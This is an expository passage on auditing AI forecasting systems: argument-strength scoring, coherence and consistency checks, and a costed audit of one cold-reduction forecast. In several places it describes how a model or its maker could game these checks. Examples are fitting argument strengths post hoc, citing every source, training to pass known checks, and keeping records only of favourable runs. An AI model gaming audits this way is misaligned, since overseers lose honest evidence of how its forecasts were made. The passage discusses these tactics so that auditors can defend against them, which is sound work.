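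A model could also choose strengths to fit a number it already had. To get 7% from a starting value of 0.10, it could keep the support at 0.3 and the vaccine argument at 0.4, and set the trial to 0.33. The calculation would be correct, but the strengths would be a post hoc rationalization. Training on Brier scores could have a similar effect, because it would reward any strengths that led to accurate forecasts. Having a separate model rate each argument without seeing the question would make this harder, but that model would also have more trouble judging how relevant the argument is.

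The method also doesn't ensure that the result is well calibrated. Freedman and colleagues ask the model how confident it is that an argument is valid and makes a compelling case, not how far the argument should move the probability. For example, the fourth reason in the colds rationale, the lack of a routine count, is valid but should hardly change the probability.

The formula also treats support and attack unequally when the starting value is far from 0.5. From 0.10, a net attack of 0.3 lowers the forecast to 0.07, which cuts the odds by about a third. A net support of 0.3 raises it to 0.37, which multiplies the odds by more than five. A developer could correct such distortions statistically, but applying the published formula to the arguments would then no longer give the final number.

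Repeated evidence is another problem. If two articles report the same trial and the system turns each into an argument with a strength of 0.5, their combined strength is 0.75. Gorur and colleagues reduce this by merging arguments on the same side that have similar meanings and averaging their strengths, so the two arguments about the trial would become one with a strength of 0.5. But similarity is only a rough guide to shared evidence, since two differently worded articles may rely on the same trial.

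### Comparing a stated number with scored arguments

A developer can also let the model state its own probability and use the formula only as a check. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* calls a forecast coherent if the stated probability and the model's scored arguments point to the same outcome. One forecast failed this check because the model scored the supporting argument 0.6 and the attacking argument 0.4, which implies 60%, but stated a probability of 40%.

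With one argument on each side, only 44% to 59% of the forecasts passed, depending on the model. In the rest, the stated number did not match the balance of the model's own arguments. The forecasts that passed were more accurate than the full set (80% versus 69% for GPT-4o mini). But the filter may have kept the easier questions, and a forecaster has to answer the hard ones too.

People do not apply this test reliably. In an online experiment, participants saw a fictional forecaster's probability and which arguments the forecaster had accepted or rejected, then said whether they agreed with the forecast. The 46 participants who passed the attention checks agreed with 76 of the 128 forecasts that failed the test. This is a reason to automate the test, although some participants may have agreed with a forecast because of their own views on the question.

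*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes an earlier system that enforced a similar rule in group debates. Someone proposes a probability, and others argue that it should be higher or lower and vote on the supporting points. The software then scores each participant from −1 to 1 by subtracting the average strength of the arguments for a lower number from that of the arguments for a higher one. A participant's own forecast must move from the proposed probability in the direction of the score, by a proportion no larger than the score. Someone with a score of −0.2 could lower a proposed 7% to 5.6% but no further. Even the maximum score of 1 would allow a rise only to 14%, so no argument could justify 20% in a single round.

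Irwin and colleagues simulated this rule with 698 forecasts from four past debates. It blocked 82% of them, and the simulation replaced each blocked forecast with the nearest permitted number. The group's overall Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204; it improved in three debates and worsened in the fourth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because software guessed the votes from people's comments and assumed a neutral vote wherever someone had not mentioned an argument. The replacements also pulled forecasts toward the group's average, which might have improved the score even if the arguments were irrelevant.

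In real use, someone whose forecast is blocked may change the number, change their votes or add new arguments. The last two options let people keep the number and adjust their reasons until the software accepts the forecast, which a language model could do in seconds.

### Asking related questions

Consistency checks ask a forecaster several logically related questions and test whether the answers can all be right. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that Intercept's product wins approval by 2034, a 25% chance that colds halve if it does, and a 2% chance if it does not. The overall chance that colds halve must then be

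0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.112

If the system also states 7% for the overall chance, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and anyone can tell this without waiting until 2040. The check does not show which number is wrong, but the agency would have to address the inconsistency, since its clean-air rule is worth making at 11.2% but not at 7%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency between forecasts by how much a gambler could win from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 7% to colds halving and 88% to colds not halving, and sells bets at those prices that pay $1 if they win. A gambler can buy both for $0.95, and one of them must win, so the gambler gains $0.05 whatever happens. The researchers tested ten kinds of check and counted a failure if the error was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to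 its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks on opposites.

Models have improved a great deal since. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that current leading models pass simple checks almost everywhere. They fail more often when they have to infer a hidden factor from records in the prompt and then combine the probabilities, as in the calculation about approval. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average errors of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, which is less than one percentage point for a forecast near 7%. Longer reasoning did not mean greater consistency. These two models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), while three less consistent models used 4,400 to 7,200.

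Forecasters may do worse on real questions than such tests suggest, because real questions contain a lot of distracting detail. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events based on share returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against their answers. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase that profit about tenfold.

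Inconsistency is a useful warning of inaccuracy. Within each model that Potash tested, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent conditional probabilities also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. Consistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and consistency and accuracy are linked partly because stronger models do better on both.

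A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One that answers 50% to every question will pass several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the model did better on those checks, but neither its results on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. An auditor should therefore keep the related questions secret until the test. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models against an opponent that searches for new inconsistencies, which would make it harder for a model to pass by learning a fixed list of checks.

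Forecasts can also become more or less consistent after the model has finished reasoning. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one third to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Bridgewater's correction would lower each to about 23%, creating a logical error because the three would add up to only 69%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites research in which methods that improved calibration left existing logical errors in place.

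*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes the opposite kind of step, in which the system forecasts a group of related questions and then reconciles the answers using both the probabilities and the reasoning traces. This improved both consistency and accuracy. But if the reconciliation moves the colds forecast from 7% to 10%, the original rationale supports a number that is no longer the forecast. An auditor should ask for the answers before and after any such step.

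The contradiction between 7% and 11.2% could also be entirely noise if each of the four answers comes from one run. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, as GPT-5.4's did, the 4.2-point gap has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Averaging 20 runs per question reduces that to about 1.1 points, small enough to distinguish the gap from noise.

### An audit of one forecast

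Consistency checks test only the numbers, so an auditor would need further tests to find out whether the 7% depends on the four stated reasons. The table sets out a possible audit, with costs based on 20 runs for each condition at $8 a run, the price of the original forecast. Runs on saved sources might be cheaper.

| Check | Who should run it | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions | Any customer or critic | New forecasts | $640 for four questions |
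| Complete records | The maker, with copies held by an outside body | Prompts, sources, all runs and corrections | Mostly storage and administration |
| Removing sources | An independent auditor | Saved sources and the same version of the system | About $34,000 for 212 sources, or $3,400 for 20 groups |
| Altered questions | Readers with no stake in the result | The rationale and new forecasts | $1,600 for ten questions, plus the readers' time |
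| Sub-claims | Customer and maker, with an outside judge | Published forecasts only | Little money, but years of waiting |

The maker has to start keeping records before it makes the forecast, because nobody can recover an unsaved run. The records should include everything the model received, including market prices, probabilities saved from earlier research, and articles it opened but did not cite. If the forecaster runs on another company's model, the maker also needs that company to agree to keep the same version available for the audit.

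A dishonest maker could keep perfect records of the runs it likes and do the others elsewhere. If single runs vary by 4.1 points around a mean of 50%, the lowest of ten will average about 44%. An outside body could reduce this risk by registering the question before the first run and comparing the number of recorded runs with the model supplier's bills. These precautions matter because the government's first records in both the census and humanities cases were incomplete.

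For the second test, the auditor should first remove all 212 sources at once. If the system still gives about 7%, the sources had little combined effect and the forecast probably came from what the model learned in training. This step adds only $160 to the cost of the 20 runs of the original version.

If the forecast does change, the auditor can remove sources one at a time, including those the rationale doesn't cite. A cited source may be there only for show if removing it makes no difference. If removing an uncited source changes the forecast a lot, the rationale has left out something important. But with 212 tests at the usual 5% standard, about ten sources would appear to matter by chance, so the auditor needs to confirm any apparent effect with a second set of runs. Removing sources in groups, such as everything about ultraviolet light, takes fewer runs. It also detects the effect of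 articles that repeat one another and of small influences that add up.

A model trained to pass this test could cite every source, so that no influential one was left out. The maker should therefore have to state roughly how much each main source moved the forecast, and the auditor should check those amounts. Even then, training might teach the model to let every source it cites, including poor ones, move the forecast a little, which would make the rationale more faithful but the forecast worse.

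The third test is whether readers can use the rationale to predict what the system would forecast if the facts were different. To test the fourth reason on colds, for example, the auditor could add to the question that the United States will start routinely counting colds in 2027. A reader who takes that reason seriously would expect a higher probability. If the system still gives 7%, that reason probably didn't affect the forecast.

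Some readers should predict the new forecasts without seeing the rationale, as in Mayne and colleagues' tests, so that the auditor can measure how much it helps. If readers miss by 10 percentage points on average without the rationale and by 6 points with it, the rationale cuts their average error by 40%. A third group should read an argument for 7% written by an unrelated model, because other models' explanations helped nearly as much as the models' own in those tests.

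To do well on this test, a maker could train its system to write rationales that cover the alterations auditors usually try. Auditors should therefore choose the alterations after the maker has submitted the rationale. The maker could also train the system to make forecasts that follow a few simple rules, which would make them easier to predict and possibly less accurate. To detect this, auditors should compare the system's Brier scores before and after the training.

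The last test turns parts of the rationale into forecasts that resolve sooner. FutureSearch's second reason was that little time remains for trials, approval and mass use. The customer and the company could agree on a sub-claim such as "an Intercept product will enter a large late-stage trial by the end of 2029". The company would give its probability and state how the outcome would change the main forecast. For example, it might give the trial a 40% chance and say that the chance of halving colds would rise to 14% if the trial starts by then and fall to 2.3% if it does not. These numbers are consistent with the original 7% forecast, because 0.40 × 0.14 + 0.60 × 0.023 is about 0.07.

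If the company chooses its own sub-claims, it can choose easy ones, or ones that hardly affect the main question. The customer or an outside specialist should therefore choose them, preferring those that would change the main forecast most. If the trial starts in 2029 and the company still gives colds a 7% chance of halving, the customer can ask why it did not raise the forecast to 14%. The company might have a good answer, such as bad news about another part of the project, and it would have to give that answer eleven years before the main question resolves.
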